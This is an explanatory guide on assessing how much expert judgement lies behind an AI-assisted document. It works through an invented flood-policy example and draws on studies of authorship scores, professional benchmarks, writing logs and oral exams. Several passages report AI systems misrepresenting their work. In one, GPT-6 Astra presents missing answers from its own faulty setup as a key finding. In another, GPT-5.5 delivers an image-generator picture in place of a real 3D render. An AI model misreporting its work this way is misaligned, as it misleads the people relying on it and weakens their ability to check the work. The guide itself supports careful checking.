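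However, the comparison was easier than an assessor's would be, because the same small model from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the AI articles, wrote the baselines and calculated the scores. When the researchers scored whole collections at once, the human articles got 1.0. Articles by another small model, Qwen3-8B, got 0.5, and Llama's own articles got 0.6 after a paraphrasing tool had reworded them, although no person had added any facts to either. A policy that the clerk got from a much stronger model with web search might contain plenty that Llama would not predict. An assessor could reduce this problem by repeating the test with several strong models, as Sharma and colleagues suggest.

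The exact score also depends on the order in which the method removes facts. A version that needs less computation removes the last remaining fact in the document each time. The Venezuelan article scored 1.0 on that version, and the two versions agreed only loosely on how the human articles ranked (a rank correlation of 0.27). The list of surprising facts is more useful to an assessor than the score.

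Sharma and colleagues say that nobody should use the score as proof of authorship or as grounds for a penalty. People often have ideas that a model would also produce, and the score may be unfair to writing on subjects that the model's training barely covered. The score also doesn't measure merit, since a model would be very unlikely to predict an error such as a closing level of 12 metres typed instead of 1.2.

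### Comparing baseline drafts by hand

An assessor can do a rougher version of this with an ordinary chatbot and an hour or two:

1. Write down the task as the author would have received it, such as "Write a road closure policy for a riverside town of 20,000 people". Leave out anything that appears only in the submitted document.
2. Ask two or three current models, with web search on, for several drafts each, about as long as the submitted document.
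3. List the submitted document's claims, recommendations and reasons in plain words.
4. Cross out everything that appears in any of the drafts, however differently worded.
5. Check what is left against records, and ask the author where it came from.

Several drafts are necessary because a model's output varies. Suppose a model includes a certain recommendation in 30% of its drafts. If an assessor generated only one draft, there would be a 70% chance that it omitted the recommendation, and the assessor might then mistake the recommendation for the author's own idea. With five drafts, the chance that all of them omit it falls to 17% (0.7⁵), and with ten it falls to 3%.

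For the flood policy, the result of comparing ten drafts might look like this:

| Claim in the submitted policy | Drafts that contain it | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers should never enter flood water. | 10 | Cross it out. |
| The forecast is a better trigger than the gauge for the underpass. | 2 | Cross it out as an idea, but ask why the council chose it. |
| The gauge lags the river by forty minutes. | 0 | Compare the gauge's log with past floods. |
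| The underpass fills in twenty-five minutes. | 0 | Ask who timed it and when. |
| Closure signs will have a blue border. | 0 | Nothing, because it hardly matters. |

The models produced neither the blue border nor the gauge's delay, so both are on the list of leftovers, and the list's length means little. The assessor has to judge which leftovers affect the decision, and may need a specialist's help.

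The leftovers may also have come from documents that the clerk gave to the model. The assessor can test this by generating another set of drafts with the town's published flood plan and gauge records attached. If the forty-minute figure appears in these drafts, a model could have worked it out from public files. If it still doesn't appear, somebody probably measured it or knew it privately, unless the author's model made it up.

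Omissions from the submitted policy can also reflect expert input. If nine of the ten baseline drafts recommend sandbags at the underpass entrance and the policy doesn't mention them, the engineer may have rejected the idea because sandbags would block the drain. But the author's own model may never have proposed sandbags, so the omission is only a reason to ask why they were left out.

### Scoring the prompt on record

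Sometimes the assessor has the prompt as well as the document. Xie and colleagues proposed a score for this situation, which Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, describe and then test. It measures how much easier the prompt makes it for a model to predict the finished text:

score = 1 − I(y|x) / I(y)

Here *x* is the prompt and *y* is the finished text. I(y) is the text's total surprisal for a model that hasn't been given the prompt, and I(y|x) is the total for a model that has. If a short notice has a surprisal of 100 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) without the prompt and 40 nats with it, the score is 1 − 40/100, or 0.6, so on this measure the person's prompt accounts for 60% of the notice.

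The score was highest when people gave the model a full draft to polish, lower when they gave it a summary, and lowest when they gave it only a title or a subject. It also matched 96% of people's judgements about which of two texts involved more human contribution. But in all of these cases, people who supplied more information also supplied more substance, so the results couldn't show whether the score was measuring information or substance.

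Amin and colleagues separated information from substance by adding random strings to prompts that contained only the title of a news article. They added eight strings, such as "PX-7A9-A11", to each prompt and asked the model to use them in its article. On a sample of 30 articles, this raised the average score by 20 percentage points, more than the 17 points gained by supplying a summary instead of a title. The measure can therefore give more credit for meaningless strings than for an expert's main conclusions.

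They then kept each article the same and changed only the prompt on record. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored its own articles as 85% human on average with the full prompt, but 15% with the random strings deleted from it. The researchers tested seven models, of up to 753 billion parameters, on 300 news items each. Removing the strings lowered the score in 2,097 of 2,100 cases, so a larger model would not solve the problem.

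The score is a weighted average over the parts of a text, and each part's weight is its share of the total surprisal. Suppose that the body of an article has 400 nats of surprisal and scores 0.40. The random strings add 100 nats and score 0.95, because a model with the prompt can copy them almost perfectly. The whole text then scores

0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.51

The strings take up very little of the article but have a fifth of the weight, because they are so hard to guess.

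Amin and colleagues accept that whether the score should credit a person for supplying the strings depends on the task. An identifier may be exactly what matters in a laboratory protocol, but it doesn't matter to the substance of a news story. Adding the strings to a polished human draft gained nothing, because its score was already high. The score fails on documents to which the person contributed little, which is where an assessor most needs it.

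Xie and colleagues also proposed a version that doesn't need the prompt and uses only the text's average surprisal to estimate the minimum a person must have contributed. Adding the eight strings to the end of Llama 3.1 8B's articles raised that estimate from 0.36 to 0.68. Sharma and colleagues' method might be open to the same trick, because its list of facts has a field for quantities and it gives higher scores to facts that a model can't predict. Sharma and colleagues did not test this, so an assessor should check by hand that the surprising facts are relevant.

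Another weakness of a recorded prompt is that the clerk may have got it from another chatbot. Amin and colleagues prove a limit on what any method can establish from the prompt and the text alone, however good the model is.

### Human ideas and expert ideas

All of these methods compare people with models, and none compares specialists with people who don't know the subject. IdeaLens labelled as human 99.6% of 3,909 essays by people learning English and 97.4% of 504 expert reviews of research proposals. Both results are correct, but a "human ideas" label is little evidence that the writer knows the subject, because a good detector will also give it to a non-expert's own hunches.

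The closest thing to a test on expert ideas used research proposals. IdeaLens labelled 43 of 48 proposals developed from experts' ideas as human, and flagged 93 of 97 that a model had developed from its own ideas. That is encouraging for experts who worry that a detector might mistake their ideas for a model's. But the test included no proposals by laypeople, so it can't show whether anything in the experts' outlines reflected their expertise.

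An expert's best advice may also be ordinary. If national guidance recommends closing underpasses based on the forecast, the engineer may be right to follow it, and every baseline draft may do the same. Her policy would then contain little that a model couldn't have written, while a worse policy full of eccentric local rules would look more original. Sharma and colleagues found a similar problem when school essays written entirely by students scored lower than news articles, which they attributed to the students using fewer little-known facts.

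Checking is the hardest expert contribution to detect with any of these methods. If the engineer checks the clerk's AI-generated policy and changes nothing, IdeaLens would correctly flag the ideas as a model's, and a comparison with baseline drafts would correctly show nothing new. The council would have to ask the engineer for her calculations to learn that she had checked the levels.

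## What the quality of a document says about who made it

Good quality is evidence of expert input only if experts produce good documents more often than models working alone. If a drainage specialist from another town found the flood policy excellent, many people would conclude that an expert must have worked on it. That inference was sound when only people wrote policies.

### What good quality is worth as evidence

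Suppose that 100 policies had an expert's input and another 100 came from a model alone. If 85 of the expert policies and 5 of the model-only ones are good, then 85 of the 90 good policies had expert input, so the chance that a good policy had it is 94%. If models improve until 70 of their policies are good, that becomes 85 of 155, and the chance falls to 55% even though the expert policies are as good as before.

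When the two kinds of document are equally common, the calculation is

chance of expert input = expert rate ÷ (expert rate + model rate)

Each rate is the share of that group's documents that have the same quality, good or poor, as the document being judged. The table assumes that 85% of expert documents are good and 15% are poor.

| Model-only documents that are good | Chance of expert input if the document is good | Chance of expert input if the document is poor |
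|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94% | 14% |
| 40% | 68% | 20% |
| 70% | 55% | 33% |
| 85% | 50% | 50% |
| 95% | 47% | 75% |

Poor quality has therefore become weaker evidence too. When models wrote good policies 5% of the time, an assessor who read a bad one and concluded that no expert had worked on it would have been wrong about one time in seven. At 70%, that assessor would be wrong one time in three. In the last row, a bad policy instead suggests that an expert worked on it.

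Experts can also use models, but a good document is still only weak evidence of expert input. If 95% of the policies that engineers write with a model's help are good, compared with 70% of those that models write alone, and the two kinds are equally common, a good policy has a 58% chance of expert input.

### Blind comparisons with professionals

Which row of the table applies depends on the kind of work. In *GDPval*, OpenAI researchers Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) compared models with professionals on a wide range of office tasks. They recruited professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to turn their own work into test tasks. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the professional's finished work. An expert would need an average of seven hours to complete one. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation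 ranked unlabelled work by the professional and by several models, spending an average of over an hour on each comparison.

In 2025 the experts rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives later scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. According to an October 2026 EconoTimes article on GPT-6 Astra's test results, OpenAI reported no score for that model, so these figures may understate what the newest models can do.

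Quality is already a poor guide to whether a professional or a model made a document. An assessor could compare one piece of work by a professional with one by a model, guess that the better one is the professional's, and toss a coin if they are equally good. With Claude Opus 4.1, the assessor would have been right at least 52.4% of the time, because the professional's work was better that often. With GPT-5.5, the professional's work was better only 15.1% of the time. The assessor would then be right at most 58% of the time, if all the remaining comparisons were ties (15.1 plus half of 84.9). If the model's work was better in half of the remaining comparisons and the rest were ties, the assessor would be right 36% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin every time.

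The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. The experts may have recognised some of the AI work and marked it up or down as a result. They also agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so two specialists could easily disagree about whether the flood policy is good.

A more important limitation for the flood policy is that GDPval's tasks come with all the context a model needs. They leave out work that depends heavily on unwritten knowledge or on talking to other people, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models performed worse with less context. A road closure policy depends on unwritten knowledge, such as who holds the key to the barriers.

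### Work that models still do badly

Models do far worse on some other professional work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results for the Remote Labor Index, which tests models on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, graphic design and data analysis. Human evaluators judged whether a model's work was at least as good as a paid professional's work on the same project. Claude Fable 5 met that standard on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The best score was 2.5% when the index came out, less than a year earlier.

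GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval and 6.3% of the freelance projects on the other test. For work like the freelance projects, good quality is still useful evidence that a professional did it. Suppose a project is equally likely to come from a professional or from Fable 5, and 85% of professionals' projects and 15.8% of Fable 5's attempts reach a given standard. A project that reaches it then has an 84% chance of being a professional's. For written work like GDPval's, the same calculation gives about 50%. These figures are rough because both tests compare pairs of work and don't measure how often each is good enough to use.

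Research and analysis may be closer to policy writing. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI staff do regularly and marked the results by the standards they apply to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting an average of 65% of the criteria. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on work that needed judgement. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, including the successors to Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

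One mistake in the October test shows what an assessor should look for. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. The equivalent in a flood policy would be treating a gauge that stops transmitting during storms as evidence that the river stays low. A competent reviewer would probably catch such an error, so finding one in an otherwise polished report suggests that nobody competent checked that part.

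But the tasks that models do well keep changing. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their collection because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt.

### Judging quality without the expertise

All these calculations assume that the assessor can tell good work from bad. Someone who doesn't know drainage will mostly notice clear prose and tidy tables, and a chatbot may be too lenient to judge the rest. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with a model that opened both pieces of work and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. It set the model's threshold so that its decisions matched people's on older systems. On newer systems the model was far too lenient, accepting 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when the human evaluators accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's when they accepted 8.33%. It still ranked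 the systems in nearly the right order, so a chatbot may be more useful for comparing two drafts than for deciding whether either is good enough.

The same test included a project to redesign a bathroom, for which the client wanted realistic pictures based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but had made it with an image generator. Its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures, which an evaluator could see only by opening the 3D file. A map of flood zones in a policy could have the same problem, so the assessor should ask for the elevation data behind it and have someone check that the map matches the data.

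Visible defects aren't a reliable sign of model-only work, because they can be easy to remove. In the GDPval tests, black squares appeared in over half of the PDFs that GPT-5 made. When the researchers told it to check its work carefully and view its files as images, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five percentage points. Signs of careful revision don't prove a person was involved, either. For the Remote Labor Index, one AI agent criticised each piece of work as a demanding client would, and another revised it until the critic was satisfied or the money ran out.

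### First-rate reasoning without an expert

An assessor might respond by treating only outstanding work as a sign of expert input. Suppose expert and model-only documents are equally common, and 20% of the expert ones are outstanding but only 1% of the model-only ones are. An outstanding document then has a 95% chance of reflecting expert input. This test would miss four out of five expert documents, and it works only while models rarely produce outstanding work.

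In some fields, the quality of a document no longer shows that an expert made it. The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school students, and its problems require full written proofs. In July 2025, a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. It worked directly from the official problem statements, within the contest's time limit, and the contest's graders marked its proofs. A reader judging by the quality of the reasoning would have credited those proofs to one of the world's best young mathematicians.

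Mathematics suits models unusually well because a problem can be stated in full and a proof checked line by line. A town's drainage problem can't be stated so completely, and a model that can earn a gold-medal score in mathematics may still have no information about when the barrier depot closes. Correctly stating that the depot closes at six is therefore stronger evidence of the engineer's involvement in the flood policy than brilliant general reasoning.

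### Whether specialists can tell the difference

Specialists might recognise an expert's thinking even when a model's answer is equally good. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser trained GPT-3 further on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, and kept the model's first four usable answers to each. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work then tried to pick his answer from the five, and succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. On two questions, they chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. Current models are far stronger than GPT-3, so the task is probably harder now.

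In the admissions-essay study described earlier, Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to read up to 100 essays each and rate how likely each essay was to be AI-written. GPTZero had labeled about half of the essays as AI-written. Given one essay with each label, the officers would have rated the AI-labeled one as more likely to be AI-written about 70% of the time. GPTZero's labels matched their judgment for 70.4% of the essays they thought were probably human and 67.8% of those they thought were probably AI-written. The essays were by applicants, not experts, and GPTZero's labels may contain errors, but even an experienced reader's impression should count for only a little.

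### Why polish has lost its value

Good writing used to be evidence that its author was capable or motivated, because it took effort that such people were more able or willing to make. Economists call this kind of evidence a costly signal. For example, a cover letter that answered every point in a job advertisement once suggested that the applicant was serious about the job, but a chatbot can now write one in seconds.

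In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied what happened to this signal on Freelancer.com, where employers post jobs and freelancers apply for them. They had a language model score how closely each application was tailored to the job. Employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who sent tailored applications before language models became available, but not afterwards. To estimate the effect of losing the signal completely, Galdin and Silbert used an economic model to simulate a market in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before language models, and the least able fifth 14% more often.

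In science, too, language models lower language barriers but weaken signals that readers have used to judge research, such as the complexity of the writing, as Nakajima and Mizuno note. For *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, published in *Science* in 2025, Kusumegi and colleagues analysed about two million preprints, which are papers posted online before formal publication, from three large repositories. Among papers without signs of model use, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published later in a journal or at a conference. Among papers with signs of model use, those with more complex writing were less likely to be published. Publication is an imperfect measure of merit, but this reversal suggests that sophisticated prose can now mislead a reader about the research behind it.

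The admissions essays improved sharply after ChatGPT's release, especially those by international applicants, and mostly in grammar, style and clarity. They improved less in how well they answered the question, in the applicant's voice, and in the evidence of leadership and commitment to public service. Isley and colleagues measured this by having a model score every essay on seven aspects of quality, then weighting the scores to best match the admissions officers' ratings. The improvement remained after they allowed for differences between each year's applicants. This suggests giving clean grammar almost no weight when judging the flood policy, and giving a little more to how well the policy deals with the town's actual problem.

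However, the better essays did not lead to better admission results. The programme banned AI but did not use detection software. Isley and colleagues compared applicants who were alike on about 400 characteristics, and estimated that each AI-written essay reduced the chance of admission by 1.5 percentage points. When they also compared essays of similar quality, the reduction was 2.6 points per essay, or about 6 points in total for a typical applicant who used AI. Applicants who used AI may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure, but the officers gave lower ratings to essays they believed were AI-written, and this held after the researchers adjusted for the essays' quality scores and GPTZero's results.

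Suspicion can change how good a document seems. An assessor who suspects that a model wrote a flood policy may mark it down, then treat the low mark as further evidence that no expert was involved, which would count the same suspicion twice. To avoid this, the assessor can ask a specialist to judge the policy before telling them about any detector result.

### One document, two histories

Even a perfect judge of a document's quality could not always tell how much a person contributed to it. Amin and colleagues, whose tests of prompt-based scoring appear in the previous section, compare two ways the same document could be produced. In the first, a person works out the claims and asks a model to polish them. In the second, an earlier chatbot session produces both the claims and the request to polish them, and a person pastes it all into a new session. The recorded prompt and the finished document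 are identical in both cases, so any method that uses only those two texts must give the same estimate of the person's contribution.

Suppose contributions range from 0 to 1, and the engineer contributed 0.8 in the first case and the clerk contributed 0 in the second.

| Estimate | Error if the engineer worked out the claims | Error if the clerk pasted them in | Larger of the two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
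| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

Moving the estimate closer to 0.8 moves it further from 0, so the two errors always add up to at least 0.8, and one of them must be at least 0.4. More generally, if the same prompt and text fit one history in which the person contributed *c* and another in which the person contributed nothing, every estimate is wrong by at least *c*/2 for one of the two histories. Picking the estimate at random doesn't help, because the two average errors still add up to at least *c*.

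The unavoidable error in an estimate grows with the amount a person could have contributed. If the engineer could have contributed at most 0.2, an estimate of 0.1 would be off by no more than 0.1. An estimate could be most wrong for the documents that seem to show the most human work.

Longer texts don't reduce this error. The total variation bound on detectors becomes less restrictive as a text gets longer, because small differences between human and AI writing add up. Here both histories produce the same document, so there are no differences to add up, and the quality is the same too. A more capable model could learn how common each history is, but telling which one occurred takes evidence of how the document was made, such as drafts or chat logs.

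Amin and colleagues point out that this is a worst case, and that estimates can still be accurate on average if people's working habits are stable. Suppose 95 of every 100 such documents come from engineers who contributed 0.8, and five from clerks who pasted in a model's claims. A method that always gives an estimate of 0.8 has an average error of only 0.04 (0.05 × 0.8). That would be accurate enough for a survey of how much engineers contribute to councils' policies. But the method would credit each of the five clerks with work they hadn't done, so the council could not use it to identify them. The average error would also grow if clerks learned that a detailed prompt earned credit and more of them began pasting one in.

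### When quality is all an assessor needs

A document's quality can show whether it is fit for use, as long as someone can check the parts that matter. If the council only wants safe closing levels, it can ask a drainage specialist to compare the policy's levels with the gauge records and the times of past floods. If the specialist finds them safe, the council can adopt them whether the engineer, the clerk or a model chose them. The same is true of a translation that someone fluent in both languages has checked against the original, or a mathematical proof that proof-checking software accepts. The drainage specialist's check also gives the policy expert input it may have lacked.

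When someone pays for or gives credit for a particular person's work, it matters who did the work as well as how good it is. If a university asks for an essay to find out how well an applicant writes, it learns little from an excellent essay written by a model. A government that pays a consultancy for its specialists' judgement is entitled to ask whether the report reflects that judgement, even if it turns out to be right.

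Who made a document also matters when nobody can check it in advance. The flood policy may include a plan for a flood larger than any on record, and no past event can show whether that plan would work. The council has to rely on somebody's judgement, so it needs to know whose. If the county later rebuilds the bridge and the river behaves differently, the council will also need someone who can explain why the closing level was 1.2 metres and work out a new one.

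## Asking for records and questioning the authors

To find out whose judgement its flood policy reflects, the council has to look beyond the finished text. It can ask for records such as drafts, chat logs and review comments, and it can question the people who worked on the policy. Either may reveal a correction or a rejected option that the final text doesn't show. But authors can forge records and rehearse answers, so it helps to know which records and answers are hard to fake.

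### Records, from hardest to easiest to make up

A folder of draft files proves little by itself, because an author who expects questions can ask a model to turn a finished policy into plausible early drafts, complete with mistakes. Records are harder to fake later if somebody else has held a copy since before any questions arose, or if the dates come from a system the author doesn't control. The table ranks common records on that basis. The order is a rough judgement, and minutes that ten people received the next day could be better evidence than a patchy revision history.

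| Record | What it can show | How it can mislead | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing-process log that a platform dates and signs | Typing, pasting and AI requests, in order | A person may have typed out a model's text from another screen. | High: keystrokes and pauses |
| Revision history on a shared service | When each passage appeared and what it replaced | A single large paste hides whatever came before it. | Moderate: deleted remarks, colleagues' edits |
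| Expert's comments that several people received, with the drafts before and after | Which claims the expert changed, and why | The expert may have asked a model for the comments. | Low to moderate: criticism of colleagues |
| Commissioning papers, such as a contract or invoice | Whom the council hired, for what and for how long | Somebody else may have done the work. | Low: fees, contact details |
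| Prompt and chat logs | What the author supplied, asked for and rejected | A model may have written the prompt, and other chats may be missing. | High: confidential or personal matters |
| Meeting notes | Which options people discussed | Somebody may have written them later. | Moderate: candid remarks |
| Draft files with no outside copy | How the wording changed | A model can produce them from the final version. | Low |

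An assessor with time for only one request should usually ask for the expert's comments, because they can show what she knew. A process log may be harder to forge, but it mostly shows how words reached the page. Honest authors often delete their drafts, so missing records are weak evidence unless the council told the authors in advance to keep them, which it can easily do when it commissions the work.

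### Revision histories and chat logs

If a revision history shows the engineer building up the underpass chapter over three weeks and lowering a closing level the morning after a site visit, that is good evidence that she worked on the chapter, especially if the council's diary confirms the visit. If thirty pages arrive in one paste, the history shows only that the text came from somewhere else, possibly her own Word file. The history is also harder to interpret when an AI agent edits the document directly because, as *Who Asked for This?* points out, one request to an agent can combine several writing decisions into a single revision.

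A chat log can show which facts the author supplied and which suggestions she turned down. Druckenmiller's log, for example, might have confirmed that he rejected many of the model's ideas. But another chatbot may have written the prompt in the log, as described earlier. Amin and colleagues add that the prompt may include templates, retrieved documents and system instructions that the author didn't write. They recommend authenticated logs and revision histories, which rule out some accounts of how a text was written but don't measure the intellectual value of anyone's contribution.

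The assessor should ask the author to open the chat in her own account, because copied text and screenshots are easy to alter. If a long prompt contains the closing levels and the reasons for them, the assessor should then look for the same figures in older records. If the engineer mentioned the forty-minute gauge delay in an email a month before the chat, the figure can't have come from that chat.

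Chat logs can contain residents' names, legal advice or private matters. The author can black these out, but then she decides what the assessor sees. As a compromise, she could scroll through the whole conversation in a meeting while the assessor takes notes but doesn't keep a copy.

### Software that records the writing

Some software records a document as the author writes it. *Who Asked for This?* reports that Grammarly Authorship distinguishes typed, pasted and AI-assisted text in the applications it supports, and can replay the session. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) describes a research editor that logs every request for an AI suggestion and whether the writer accepted or ignored it. Records of ignored suggestions are especially useful to an assessor because the finished text contains no sign of them. *IRIS* (Zhou, Chen and Chung, 2026) describes a tool that infers from keystroke logs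 what kind of work a writer was doing at each point, and lets the writer filter that history by topic or ask questions about it in plain language. The tool is for writers reviewing their own work, but an engineer could use something similar to find the day she changed a closing level.

In *Humanly*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a writing platform that logs 27 kinds of activity, including typing, pasting, AI requests and leaving the page. At the end it issues a certificate whose digital signature reveals any later change to the signed parts. Of the seven commercial products they compared it with, only Turnitin's and Grammarly's also log AI assistance, according to public documentation. In one informal check in June 2026, GPTZero's scan rated as human a text that GPTZero's own writing assistant had generated.

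An AI agent can now operate a browser and type a document into an editor that logs the typing. Zhu and colleagues trained a detector to catch this from typing rhythm and editing behaviour. It caught 17 of 20 sessions in which OpenAI's Codex did the typing, and flagged none of 17 human sessions. With so few human sessions, the real false-positive rate could still be as high as about 16%. The detector also doesn't help when someone reads a model's text off a phone and types it in, which Zhu and colleagues acknowledge their certificate can't rule out.

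Thirty people who tried writing on the platform gave it an average of 3.7 out of 5 on questions about accountability, proof of authorship and anxiety. Some were uneasy about being recorded in such detail. Zhu and colleagues argue that writers should know what the system logs, who can see it and how long it keeps the data. For a council, logging every employee's keystrokes to settle an occasional question about a policy would probably be excessive.

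### Following one comment through three drafts

An invented example, a clause on reopening an underpass, shows what to look for in an expert's comments. A clerk asked a model for the first draft, and an engineer commented on it by email, copying in the highways manager.

| Date | Record | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Draft 1 | "The Council will reopen the underpass when the bridge gauge falls below 1.2 metres." |
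| 5 March | Engineer's comment | "The gauge tells us nothing about the underpass. In 2019 the water stood there for three hours after the rain stopped." |
| 6 March | Draft 2 | "The Council will reopen the underpass three hours after the rain stops." |
| 9 March | Engineer's reply | "Three hours was one flood, not a rule. Somebody has to go and look. Check the manhole cover too, because it lifts." |
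| 10 March | Draft 3 | "The duty officer reopens the underpass after checking on site that the road is clear of water and the manhole cover is in place." |

The assessor can work backwards from the final clause. The site check first appears on 10 March, the day after the engineer asked for it in an email explaining the change. The highways manager's copy confirms the date, and the council's records from 2019 may confirm the three hours. If they do, the engineer supplied a local fact and then noticed that the clerk had misread it. Draft 3 shows neither contribution. A model asked for a cautious rule could have written it, and an assessor who only compared it with baseline drafts might dismiss the site check as something any model would suggest.

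The emails would be much weaker evidence if the engineer had written only "Looks good", or if the clerk had ignored her reply. Counting the comments isn't enough, because twenty corrections to commas would show less expertise than these two comments. The engineer might also have asked a chatbot what was wrong with Draft 1. Its answer could have included the objection to the gauge, but it couldn't reliably have included how long the water stood in 2019 without access to a record of the flood. The assessor could ask her how she knows that the manhole cover lifts.

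### Why questions produce better evidence

A finished policy contains a fixed amount of evidence. Schnell contrasts this with the imitation game Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with unseen respondents and tries to tell a machine from a person. The interrogator can base each question on the last answer, so she can pursue a vague reply or return to a contradiction.

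Schnell applies the formula for the best average error, ½(1 − TV), to whole conversations, so TV measures how differently the two kinds of respondent would answer. An interviewer can choose questions that increase TV, whereas a detector is limited to the TV of the submitted text. In principle, choosing questions during the conversation can't be worse than using a fixed list, because the interviewer can always follow the list.

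Suppose the policy's named author is equally likely to have worked it out herself or pasted it from a model. She would answer yes to "Did you write this?" either way, so the total variation distance (TV) between the two cases is 0 and the assessor can only guess. A question about a blocked drain might get a sound answer from 90% of authors who did the work and 30% of those who didn't, which gives a TV of 0.6 and a best average error of 20%. The assessor then asks everyone who answered well to explain their reasoning. If 90% of the genuine authors in this group and 20% of the others in it can do so, 81% of all genuine authors and 6% of all the others pass both questions. TV rises to 0.75, and the error falls to 12.5%.

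An interview shows what somebody understands now, which may differ from what they contributed in March. The clerk could study the policy for a week and explain it well. The engineer might be nervous, and Schnell notes that time pressure and verbal fluency also affect performance. Still, if the council mainly wants someone who can defend and revise the closing levels, it needs to test present understanding.

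### How to interview a named expert

The assessor should choose a few important passages to ask about beforehand and write down what a good answer would contain. Putting the same questions to a chatbot that has a copy of the policy also helps, because its answers show what a person could say without knowing the town. The expert should have the policy and her notes, since this isn't a memory test. Four or five questions should be enough. *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* (2025) describes a version of the University of Oxford's viva (an oral examination on submitted work) in which a chatbot asks that many, starting with an open question about a specific detail.

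For the underpass clauses, the main questions could be:

1. Why did you choose this option and not another? The assessor might ask why the council relies on the forecast when it could put a sensor in the underpass. A good answer compares the two and admits a drawback, while a poor one repeats the clause.
2. What did you remove, and why? The assessor can compare the answer with the revision history. An expert who removed nothing should at least be able to explain what she checked.
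3. What would change your recommendation? "A second drain" is a useful answer, because somebody could work out its effect. "A change in circumstances" is not.
4. What would you do in this new case? Suppose leaves have blocked the drain and the forecast is 15 mm of rain in three hours. The policy closes the road above 20 mm, so someone who knows only the text might leave it open. The engineer would probably close it, because the threshold assumes a working drain.

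After each answer, the assessor can ask "How do you know?" and check whatever record the expert mentions. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), a report on a workshop for computing teachers, raises the idea of having students modify their homework during an oral exam. The assessor could likewise ask the engineer to rewrite the clause on the spot to cover the blocked drain.

### What oral examinations have found

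*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes a New York University course on managing AI products. Students handed in thoughtful, well-written project analyses, but many couldn't explain a single decision in their own work when their teachers questioned them in class. The teachers thought the gap was too consistent to blame on nerves.

They then had a voice AI examine 36 students in autumn 2025, for an average of 22 minutes each, and 37 in spring 2026, for an average of 30. It asked about each student's own project and then about a case from the course. Three language models marked each transcript separately, then read one another's reasoning and revised their marks. All three agreed on 29% of the autumn marks before revision and 74% after. In spring, agreement rose from 49% to 86%.

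Before the autumn revision, Gemini's marks averaged 16.3 out of 20 and Claude's averaged 13.0, so an assessor who lets one model judge an interview could get a different result by switching models. Agreement between markers also doesn't show that an exam identifies who did the work. Ipeirotis and Rizakos call their paper a field report rather than a controlled study, and it doesn't report how often honest students failed to explain their own work.

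The workshop participants' most consistent objection was that oral exams are hard to run for large classes. Ipeirotis and Rizakos estimate that a 30-minute exam on their system costs about $3.40 at full voice prices, compared with about $21 per student for two human examiners. An assessor with only one flood policy to check doesn't have this problem of scale and can talk to the engineer in person.

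Meeting in person also reduces the risk that AI is helping the expert live. The assessor could interview the engineer at the underpass and ask them to point out where the water collects. Voice AI that can conduct an exam could presumably also help someone pass one. The students had to record themselves with a webcam and microphone, partly to deter such help, but a recording might not reveal an earpiece or a second screen. Fluent answers over a video call deserve somewhat less weight than answers given in person, though many honest experts will prefer a call.

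### Disclosure statements

A disclosure statement is an author's account of how they used AI. A good one lists the tools and dates, identifies the parts of the document the tools affected, separates help with ideas from help with wording, and describes what the author did with the output. Besides the contributions described at the start, Schnell lists the version of each model in his statement. He also says that one of them occasionally edited the language of sections he had rewritten, and that he asked two models to criticise the paper before he submitted it.

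For the flood policy, "We used AI to improve readability" would be almost useless. A better statement would be:

> On 3 March the clerk asked ChatGPT for a first draft. The engineer replaced its closing levels with her own, based on ten years of gauge records, and rewrote the underpass clauses. ChatGPT then corrected the grammar throughout. The engineer checked every closing level in the final version on 12 March.

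An assessor could test each of those sentences against a log, a draft or the engineer's calculations.

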